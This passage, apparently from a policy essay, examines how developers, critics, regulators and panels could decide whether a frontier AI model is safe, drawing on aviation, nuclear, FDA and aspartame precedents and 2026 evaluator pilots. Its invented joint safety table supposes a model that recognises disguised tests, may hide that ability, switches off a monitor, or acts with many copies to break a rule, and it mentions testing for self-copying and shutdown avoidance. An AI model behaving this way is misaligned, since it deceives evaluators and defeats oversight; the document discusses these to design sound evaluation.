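This didn't end the argument. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and objected to news coverage presenting it as a leading theory. The consortium declined to give a verdict, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that theorists could change their claims about particular brain areas while keeping the mathematical core of their theory. *Protocol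 for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests on monkeys and mice.

Agreeing on the criteria beforehand made it hard for anyone to deny that a prediction had failed, but they could still argue about how much the failure mattered. A decision-maker with a release date usually can't wait for the next experiment, as scientists can, so the two sides should also specify beforehand, in their joint safety document, what each result would mean for the decision.

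#### AI risk

The closest precedent for a dispute over frontier AI is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they argued online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

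Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited how governments and the public had started responding to AI.

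Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, whose answers might change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

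The groups also mostly had different questions. The worried participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems actually seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies. These questions reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group had in mind the many species that died out after humans arrived.

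This is discouraging, but the question was much harder than those in a typical safety case. Nobody could test in eight weeks what AI would do by 2100, while two sides can investigate now whether a particular model can recognise a disguised test.

#### The participants' opinions

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most thought the collaboration was harder than their usual research but produced better work, and 27 would do it again. About 34% reported that someone had changed their views, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results supported their opponent's position more than their own.

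Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the replies probably came from people who had better experiences. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) want journals to make the method part of peer review, but they concede in *Keep your enemies close* that researchers are often reluctant to take part at first.

### A joint document for the example

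No developer and critic appear to have written a document like this about a particular frontier model. (METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports come closest, but the two didn't write them together.) In the running example, it would start with an agreed description of the model and its proposed six-month deployment, and each side's position in words that the other accepts. The main part would be a list of the disputed points, along these invented lines:

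| Disputed point | Agreed test | What the sides agree the results would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise the disguised tests? | Mix disguised tests with records of real use and see whether the model can tell them apart | If it does no better than chance, the critic drops the objection. If it is right over 60% of the time, the developer stops relying on those tests. In between, the point stays open |
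| What might many copies do together? | Give 1,000 copies a shared task in a sealed environment where breaking a rule would help them | If they cooperate to break it, the developer will not run copies together. If they don't, the critic accepts groups of up to 100 |
| Why did the model switch off a monitor? | Repeat the task with an instruction that nobody could misread | If the model does it again, the developer withdraws the explanation that it misread the instruction |
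| Is a 0.1% risk of catastrophe acceptable? | None | The decision-maker has to choose |

The critic could object to the first test because a model might hide its ability to tell the difference. This objection is much more useful before the test than after the model has passed. The two sides could then add a test that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a study of its internal workings.

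#### Agreeing on the decision without agreeing on the risk

The two sides may not need to converge as much as the forecasting project suggests. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the safety case is flawed and the critic thinks there is a 40% chance. The risks are as before (0.01% if the case is sound, 1% if it is flawed), and both sides accept the test from the earlier calculation, which catches 90% of flaws and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound cases. Bayes' rule gives these results:

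| | Developer's estimate of the risk | Critic's estimate of the risk | Verdict at a 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.06% | 0.41% | They disagree |
| After a pass | 0.02% | 0.08% | Both would approve |
| After a fail | 0.33% | 0.86% | Both would refuse |

They still disagree about the risk after the test, and a fail widens the gap between their estimates, but they agree on the verdict either way. Similarly, one sceptic in the forecasting project wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

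This depends on both sides trusting the test. If the critic thinks the test would catch only half of all flaws, the critic's estimate after a pass is still 0.28%, and the two sides still disagree about the verdict. They should therefore first agree on how good the test is, perhaps by trying it on models with planted faults.

#### What is left to decide

Besides setting the threshold, the decision-maker has to decide what to do about results that fall between the agreed limits and judge whether a cap of 100 copies is strict enough. They also have to check for hazards that both sides missed, such as theft of the model's weights, which the document above still leaves out.

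### Is it worth doing?

The main benefit is that the two sides choose the tests before they know the results. If a developer has agreed that a second disabled monitor would refute its explanation, it can't easily dismiss one as a fluke afterwards. The two sides also waste less time attacking claims that nobody made. But there are four serious worries about this approach.

**The critic may adopt the developer's framing.** A developer has more staff and knows the system better, so it will often write the first draft, and a critic who edits a draft tends to argue about what is in it. McQueen and Müller's procedure would make this worse, because the author supervises the critic's objections to make sure they don't rest on a misunderstanding. That is reasonable between two philosophers, but a developer could use it to remove awkward points. In a safety dispute, the arbiter should write the draft,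 and the developer should be able to correct factual errors in an objection but not veto it.

**Adversarial collaboration can work even if the losing side doesn't concede.** Scientists rarely admit defeat, even when they have little to lose except their reputations. A developer might lose billions and a critic might lose donors, so they may be even less willing to concede. But if the arbiter has a record of what both sides said each result would mean, the decision-maker can apply it even if the loser objects. A developer that refuses to agree to any test it might fail is a harder problem. The arbiter can report the refusal, and if the developer has the burden of persuasion, it should lose the point.

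**Adversarial collaboration takes months.** The forecasting project took eight weeks without running any experiments, and Cogitate took years. The proposed deployment lasts only six months, and a newer model might replace this one before the report is ready. Mellers and colleagues recommend strict deadlines, partly because delays cause conflict. AI tools may also help. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to assist a collaboration between psychologists (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

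An easier substitute is for the decision-maker's own staff to map the arguments in the safety case and the counter-case, which they could do in a few days. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about AI risk that optimists and pessimists made on a podcast, and suggests that such a map gives an outside observer much of what a collaboration would. But the podcast guests never confirmed that the map represented them correctly, whereas both sides sign a joint document.

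**Agreement can hide a shared blind spot.** This is the most dangerous of the four, because readers relax when two opponents agree. The income study's $100,000 threshold is a small example. The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger one in a 2022 tournament that also brought together AI experts and sceptical forecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and the forecasters gave it 2.3%. The two groups disagreed about AI, but both badly underestimated its progress. Their accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so a decision-maker couldn't have used it to tell which group to believe about catastrophes.

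### Separate cases first, then a joint statement

A compromise is for the developer and the critic to write separate documents and then produce a short joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. English civil courts have worked this way for decades. After the expert witnesses on each side have written their reports, the judge can order them to meet and write a joint statement. Under the Civil Procedure Rules and the practice direction that goes with them, the statement lists

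- the points on which the experts agree;
- the points on which they disagree, with brief reasons;
- anything that could be done to resolve the remaining disagreements;
- any important issues that nobody had raised.

The last item is a useful prompt to look for blind spots. Several other rules deal with the pressures on the experts. Lawyers normally don't attend the meeting, and the experts don't need their clients' permission to sign. Their discussion can't be mentioned at trial unless the parties agree, so the experts can concede a point without worrying about being quoted. Anything the experts agree on binds the parties only if the parties accept it.

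The procedure can still fail if one expert signs under pressure. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a man injured in a road accident sued the psychologist he had hired as his expert. According to his claim, the opposing expert drafted their joint statement after a telephone call. It said that he didn't have post-traumatic stress disorder, contrary to the psychologist's earlier view, and that she had found him deceitful. The psychologist signed it unchanged. She later said that it didn't reflect what she had agreed, but that she had felt under some pressure. He settled for much less than he had hoped. The Supreme Court ruled that expert witnesses are not immune from such claims by their own clients.

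Joint expert statements in court are only a partial precedent. An expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client, but a developer's safety engineer has no such duty to the decision-maker and may own shares in the company. A regulator could create such a duty and protect engineers who sign something their employer dislikes. Joint statements are also hard to evaluate, because courts rarely find out whether their verdicts were right.

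Writing separately first protects the critic's independence, and comparing the two documents shows which hazards only one side thought of. But by the time the two sides meet, they already know most of the test results, so they lose the main benefit of collaborating. A better order would be to agree on the main tests while the developer is still building the model, then write the two cases separately, and leave perhaps two weeks at the end for the joint statement. The critic would need access to the model earlier than most developers now allow. But if the two sides never finished the joint statement, the decision-maker would still have two complete arguments and a record of what each side predicted the tests would show.

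## Developer, regulator or independent panel: the case for each as decider

Even with two complete arguments and a joint statement, someone still has to decide. The obvious candidates are the developer, a government regulator and a panel of independent experts. Ideally the decider would

- understand the technology well enough to recognise a bad argument about it;
- have access to the system and its test records;
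- have no stake in the outcome;
- have the authority to stop a deployment;
- answer to the people who bear the risk;
- decide quickly enough for the answer to matter.

No candidate does well on all six criteria. People usually come to know a system well by working on it, which also gives them a stake in it, so a decider with no stake usually knows the system less well.

Deciding involves three jobs, which different people can do. Finding the facts, such as whether the model in the running example recognised the disguised tests, mainly takes expertise and access. Setting the acceptable risk, such as the 0.1% threshold, takes legitimacy, because engineers have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. Giving or refusing permission takes legal power, because without it the decider can only give advice.

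### The developer

A developer already has the expertise and access needed to judge the system, and it can decide in days. It also faces lawsuits and loses customers when it makes mistakes. A regulator that repeated all of the developer's checks would need nearly as many engineers as the developer.

American aviation has relied on this reasoning for over 50 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). With this system in place, US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

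Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

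The FAA's delegation programme was supposed to cover routine, low-risk work, leaving the agency to examine anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

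Boeing's knowledge didn't reliably reach the FAA. Some of these employees raised safety problems inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some experts also doubt that closer certification would have helped. They told a government review that the MAX would not have been safer if it had been treated as a wholly new aircraft instead of a new version of the 737, as Boeing had requested. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". But the figures on delegation and staffing come from the transport department's inspector general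 and an international technical review, so they don't depend on the committee's politics.

The MAX also shows the limits of liability. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of safety and quality cases. Its gross profits over the five years when most of the violations occurred exceeded $80 billion. Boeing faced far larger penalties only after the crashes had killed 346 people.

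Liability works even worse for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth £50 billion that causes £500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. If the developer sets its risk threshold by the earlier formula, B ÷ (B + L), but counts only the losses it would bear, it will accept roughly ten times as much risk as it should.

Developers can still make good decisions when a problem is clear and cheap to fix. In May 2017 Boeing stopped MAX flights after its engine supplier reported possibly defective parts, and it delivered the first aircraft less than a week later. Delegating the decision to developers also seems reasonable for technology that everyone understands. But much of what matters about a frontier AI model is new and hard for outsiders to assess, as MCAS was.

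### The regulator

A regulator can refuse permission, doesn't profit from granting it, and answers to elected politicians. It can also learn from the mistakes of every company it oversees.

Britain's nuclear industry shows how a regulator can decide without taking over the developer's work. The company that holds the site licence writes the safety case and remains responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets hold points, such as restarting a reactor after a periodic inspection, which the company can't pass without ONR's permission. ONR's specialists examine the parts of the safety case that matter most and judge them against published principles. Clymer and colleagues want AI regulators to publish similar guidelines, so that developers know what evidence to provide and outside experts can criticise the standard.

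In 2018, inspectors found about 370 cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at the Hunterston B power station in Scotland, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. One worry was that an earthquake could distort a cracked core and block the control rods that shut the reactor down. The owner, EDF, kept the reactor shut and wrote a new safety case. In August 2020 the regulator, ONR, let it run for about six more months, after which EDF would need permission again. EDF closed the station for good in January 2022. ONR never had to prove that the reactor was dangerous, and it allowed the reactor to run only for a period for which it accepted EDF's argument.

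But Hunterston B had been running since 1976, so ONR's specialists had decades of data about how such reactors age. An AI regulator would often have to judge a model a few weeks old.

Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which political scientists call "regulatory capture". The House investigators used that term for the FAA's relationship with Boeing. They found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, for example over protecting the 787 from lightning. In a survey of FAA staff, 56% of those in aircraft certification thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

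A regulator may also know too little to disagree with the developer. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and two technical staff for each aircraft programme. An AI regulator would have to hire from the same small group of people as the developers, who can pay far more.

Even an expert, independent regulator may be too cautious, because the people harmed by a product it approves are much easier to identify than the people who would have benefited from one it refuses.

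### The independent panel

A panel can bring in experts who don't work for either the developer or the regulator. The best-known examples are the FDA's advisory committees. Clymer and colleagues like that the members are outside experts who vote, that the public can often take part, and that the discussion goes on the public record unless it involves trade secrets.

The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, and published counts suggest that it departs from them between an eighth and a quarter of the time. When it agrees with a committee, it might have reached the same decision without one. The FDA also chooses most of the questions the committees consider.

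In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee voted that the one successful trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was not good enough evidence that the drug worked. The other member was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed a protein from the brain and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that question. Three of its members resigned. In 2024 the manufacturer announced that it was abandoning the drug.

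An agency can also ignore advice for years. According to *Advising or Legitimizing* (2019), an expert board told the FDA in 1954 that it was too early to allow uncontrolled distribution of foods containing cyclamate, an artificial sweetener. Little was known about the effects of eating a lot of it for a long time. The FDA didn't ban cyclamate until 1969.

The FDA's leaders, its middle managers, academic scientists, companies and consumer groups have long disagreed about what the committees are for, according to the National Academies' *Recurring Issues*. In the 1970s, some in Congress suspected that the experts were too close to the industries they advised on. That worry would be serious for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on one for funding or access.

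### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious kind of panel, which became known as the science court. Scientists who disagreed in public were confusing voters and politicians. Kantrowitz wanted the court to rule on the scientific facts and leave policy decisions to the political process.

A presidential task force worked out a procedure in 1976, which Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1993), in *The Science Court Experiment*, reprinted. It went roughly like this:

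1. Each side lists the factual claims that its position depends on.
2. The other side accepts or challenges each claim.
3. The two sides try to reword the disputed claims so that both can accept them.
4. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, hear evidence on the claims that remain. Each side can cross-examine the other.
5. The judges publish their findings but don't recommend a policy.

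According to *Proposed Science Court*, a science court's judges would have to say what is unknown as well as what is known, and their findings would hold only until new evidence appeared. Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* uses President Reagan's missile defence programme as an example. A science court could rule on whether the system was technically feasible, but not on whether the country should build it.

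Nobody ever gave the science court a full trial. The governor of Minnesota offered one to farmers and power companies fighting over a high-voltage line, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it should cover. Kantrowitz (1993), in *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, describes his efforts to arrange a major public test.

### The nearest trial: aspartame

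The closest thing to a science court was a panel on the sweetener aspartame. The FDA approved aspartame for dry foods in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how related substances damage animals' brains, objected, and so did James Turner, a lawyer for a consumer group. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in return for the FDA's first Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists.

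The Board took years to begin. FDA investigators questioned the quality of research by the manufacturer, G. D. Searle, and the agency suspended its approval while auditors checked 15 studies. They found some problems but concluded that the studies were authentic. Searle, the objectors and the FDA's food bureau then each nominated five scientists, and the acting commissioner chose one from each list, according to the GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987). (The GAO audits the government for Congress.)

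The Board heard three days of evidence in early 1980. Unlike Kantrowitz's court, it had to decide whether to allow the product, not just find the facts. Its decision would stand unless the FDA's commissioner overturned it.

On 1 October 1980 the Board rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage. An adult would have to drink about 24 litres of sweetened drink in one sitting to reach even a cautious estimate of a dangerous level, according to the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981). But the Board agreed with Olney that the evidence didn't rule out brain tumours, and withdrew approval until Searle did more animal tests.

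Searle's two-year study of rats had these results:

| Group | Rats | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 |

The Board combined the results for the two lower doses, and did the same for the two higher ones. This gave tumour rates of about 3% and 4%, which suggested that more aspartame might cause more tumours. The food bureau objected that the study's design didn't include these combinations, and that trying extra analyses makes a false pattern more likely.

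Another study had a tumour rate of 3.5% among rats that received no aspartame. The Board disregarded the study because it thought this rate was bizarre when published studies of the same strain reported rates below 1%. The bureau replied that researchers in some of those studies had searched less thoroughly for tumours and that other data showed rates of 2% or 3%. It wanted to compare the treated rats with the untreated rats in the same study, and that comparison showed no sign of harm.

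The Board also mistakenly reported that two rats with tumours had died at 8 and 16 weeks, which would have been alarmingly early. They died at about 69 and 76 weeks.

The decision then went to Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been commissioner for less than three months. Five FDA scientists advised him on the tumour question, and three were not convinced that the studies ruled tumours out. UPI (1987) reported that one, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in a memo and wouldn't recommend approval. Hayes sided with the food bureau and approved aspartame on 18 July 1981.

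Hayes accepted that Searle had the burden of proof and that the FDA did not have to approve an additive whose safety was still in a "grey area". Ten months earlier, his predecessor had refused to approve cyclamate because its makers had not shown that it was safe, as the FDA's *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980) records. Olney and Turner argued that aspartame had not been shown to be safe either. Hayes applied the same rule but judged the evidence for aspartame's safety to be stronger than they did.

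The GAO found that the FDA had followed its procedures and saw no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame, but it didn't judge the science. The Board's chairman told the GAO in 1986 that he thought a serious tumour risk was unlikely and saw no reason to withdraw approval, though he still believed the Board had been right to want more proof. Another Board member thought Searle had answered the Board's questions.

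Food safety authorities have mostly agreed with Hayes since then, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2023, on limited evidence. But Hayes's conclusion could be right even if the evidence for it was too weak at the time.

### Can anyone separate facts from values?

The main objection to a science court is that values affect how people judge the facts. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that we can't debate the science separately from the policy it will inform. She also considers Kantrowitz's version elitist and would rather redesign the court than abandon it.

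The aspartame case supports the first point. FDA statisticians calculated that the rat studies had a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 20 percentage points in the tumour rate, but only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise of five points. They were using a test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if aspartame had no effect. From these figures we can work out how much a negative result should count:

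| Possible effect of aspartame | Chance that a study misses it | Likelihood ratio of a negative result, in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more tumours per 100 rats | 10% | 9.5 |
| 5 more tumours per 100 rats | 72% | 1.3 |

A negative result was therefore good evidence against a large effect, but very weak evidence against a smaller one. Searle would have needed 320 rats of each sex in each dose group, instead of 40, to have a 90% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Two of Hayes's other advisers thought the huge doses made up for the small number of rats, since one group received 300 to 400 times the acceptable daily intake for people. That depended on how the risk changes with the dose, which the studies couldn't show. Calling aspartame safe therefore meant judging how large a risk it was acceptable to miss.

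Kantrowitz's defenders can reasonably reply that a panel that can't avoid value judgements can still point them out. It could have reported that the studies showed no sign of harm compared with their own untreated rats, that some comparisons with other studies were more worrying, and that the studies would probably have missed a rise of five percentage points. Someone accountable to the public could then have decided whether that was good enough.

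The people who set the acceptable risk can also make many of these choices before anyone sees the results. For an AI model, they could specify how small an effect the tests must be able to detect, which models to compare it with, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. This wouldn't cover every choice, because some problems appear only once the data are in. But it would leave the fact-finders less room to choose a method that gives the answer they want.

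### Combining them

Since no single decider is good at everything, most real systems combine them.

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does most of the checking, regulator oversees it | Boeing 737 MAX | Speed and knowledge | The regulator may never hear about a problem |
| Developer writes the safety case, regulator decides | British nuclear power | Clear responsibility | The regulator needs its own experts |
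| Panel advises, regulator decides | FDA advisory committees | Outside experts in public | The regulator can ignore the advice |
| Panel decides unless the regulator overrules it | Aspartame | The regulator has to answer the panel | Two slow decisions instead of one |

For frontier AI, the most promising combination is probably a panel that finds the facts, an accountable public body that sets the acceptable risk beforehand, and a regulator that gives or refuses permission. If the regulator departs from the panel's findings, it should have to publish its reasons. It should also say whether it disputes the facts or accepts a different level of risk, because otherwise it can present a political choice as a scientific one.

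Hayes gave detailed reasons for overruling the Board, so others could check them. But he also cited a new Japanese study as extra support, though no party at the hearing had had a chance to criticise it. His advisers also raised concerns about the number of rats after the hearing, and the food bureau didn't see those concerns until years later. A better rule would be to send important new evidence or objections back to the panel and both sides for a quick reply.

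A stricter option is to require both the panel and the regulator to approve the model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each wrongly rejects 10% of safe models and wrongly approves 20% of unsafe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The results would be:

| Rule | Safe models refused | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One of them decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 19% | 4% |
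| Either can approve | 1% | 36% |

Requiring approval from both the panel and the regulator makes sense if approving an unsafe model is much worse than refusing a safe one. The benefit would be smaller than if their mistakes were independent, because a panel and a regulator that read the same evidence will often make the same mistakes.

Speed is a problem for any arrangement with a panel. The Board took eight months to rule after its hearing, and the FDA took more than nine months after that to overrule it. A model might be obsolete by then. A standing panel could work much faster, because its members would already be vetted and could inspect models before the developer files its safety case.

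### Appeals and reopening a decision

Some mistakes can be caught without an appeal if both sides see a draft first. If the Board had shown them one, someone would probably have noticed that the two rats' ages were wrong before the error affected the ruling. AI panels could allow a few days for this check.

Courts are better at checking whether a regulator followed the law than at judging technical evidence. After the FDA approved aspartame for soft drinks in 1983, the objectors sued for a hearing and lost in two courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An appeal on the technical merits should go to different experts, who could limit their review to specific errors. Hayes rejected Turner's request for a new hearing partly because it identified no deficiency serious enough to justify one.

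Both sides should be able to appeal. The model can stay unreleased while a developer appeals a refusal, but if a critic appeals an approval, the decision-maker has to choose whether to allow the release before the appeal is decided. Waiting makes sense if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because a successful appeal could not undo their publication.

New evidence is a reason to reopen a decision, even one that was right at the time. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may find new ways around a model's safeguards, and that a model may become more dangerous if it keeps learning. But the people who approved a system may be reluctant to admit that it is unsafe. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, an FAA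 analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

Suspending an approval should take less evidence than revoking it permanently. A regulator could suspend access to a model as soon as there was credible evidence against an important claim in the safety case, then give the developer a few weeks to answer. Someone who had no part in the original approval should decide whether to restore it.

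## Who decides on frontier AI systems today

At the end of 2026, the company that built a frontier AI model decides whether to release it. No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes the company wait for permission, though the European Commission can order it to withdraw a model. Some companies now let outside evaluators work in their offices, but the evaluators can only criticise a release, not stop it.

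### Inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and each leaves the final decision inside the company.

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They first had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that chooses some of its directors. The third version, from February 2026, drops the promise to stop unilaterally and relies more on published risk reports, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a veto.

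Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, can also halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general secured this power for the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It is probably the strongest internal check at any of the three companies.

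The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest to the procedure in earlier sections. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, staff write a safety case. The model can't be generally released until an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate.

Much therefore depends on whether a model has reached the level that triggers the stricter rules, and on which side loses if nobody can tell. In two cases from 2025, companies chose caution when they were unsure. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies still released the products, with the extra safeguards in place. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic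 has crossed its threshold for automated research show that the question is still unresolved.

Employees can object at all three companies, but none of the frameworks makes an employee's objection binding or requires anyone to write a counter-case. California law protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to report, but the company can still go ahead after a report.

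### Evaluators in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*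 reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

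OpenAI followed in November with pilots by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they are much narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected safety tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents |
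| Veto over the report | None | None |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in agreed categories, and decides what falls into each category | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None announced | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, but the full report goes to the committee that can halt one |

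Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and pays for computing but not for their work.

The last row of the table matters because an evaluator without a veto can still affect a release if someone with a veto reads the full report. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the Safety and Security Committee. But the committee doesn't have to act on Transluce's findings, or explain a decision not to.

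Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can detect such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By early December, it had used this right to warn that restrictions on its access might prevent a firm conclusion, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

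The pilots are also much more restrictive than Altman's original pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord but not the pledge. If that is right, the Accord requires little, because a company can apparently keep its promise under it by giving outsiders six weeks with a few models.

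Both companies want some control over when and how findings come out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include giving a company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible when a finding would show criminals how to get around a safeguard. But if the company releases the model during the delay, the public learns of the problem only after the decision to release it. A better rule would allow the delay only while the model stays unreleased, or require the finding to go straight to someone who can stop the release.

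The federal government also tests models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A testing agreement does not by itself give the government the power to refuse a model.

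### Is METR a meaningful check?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and gives three main reasons.

Gyges thinks METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic.

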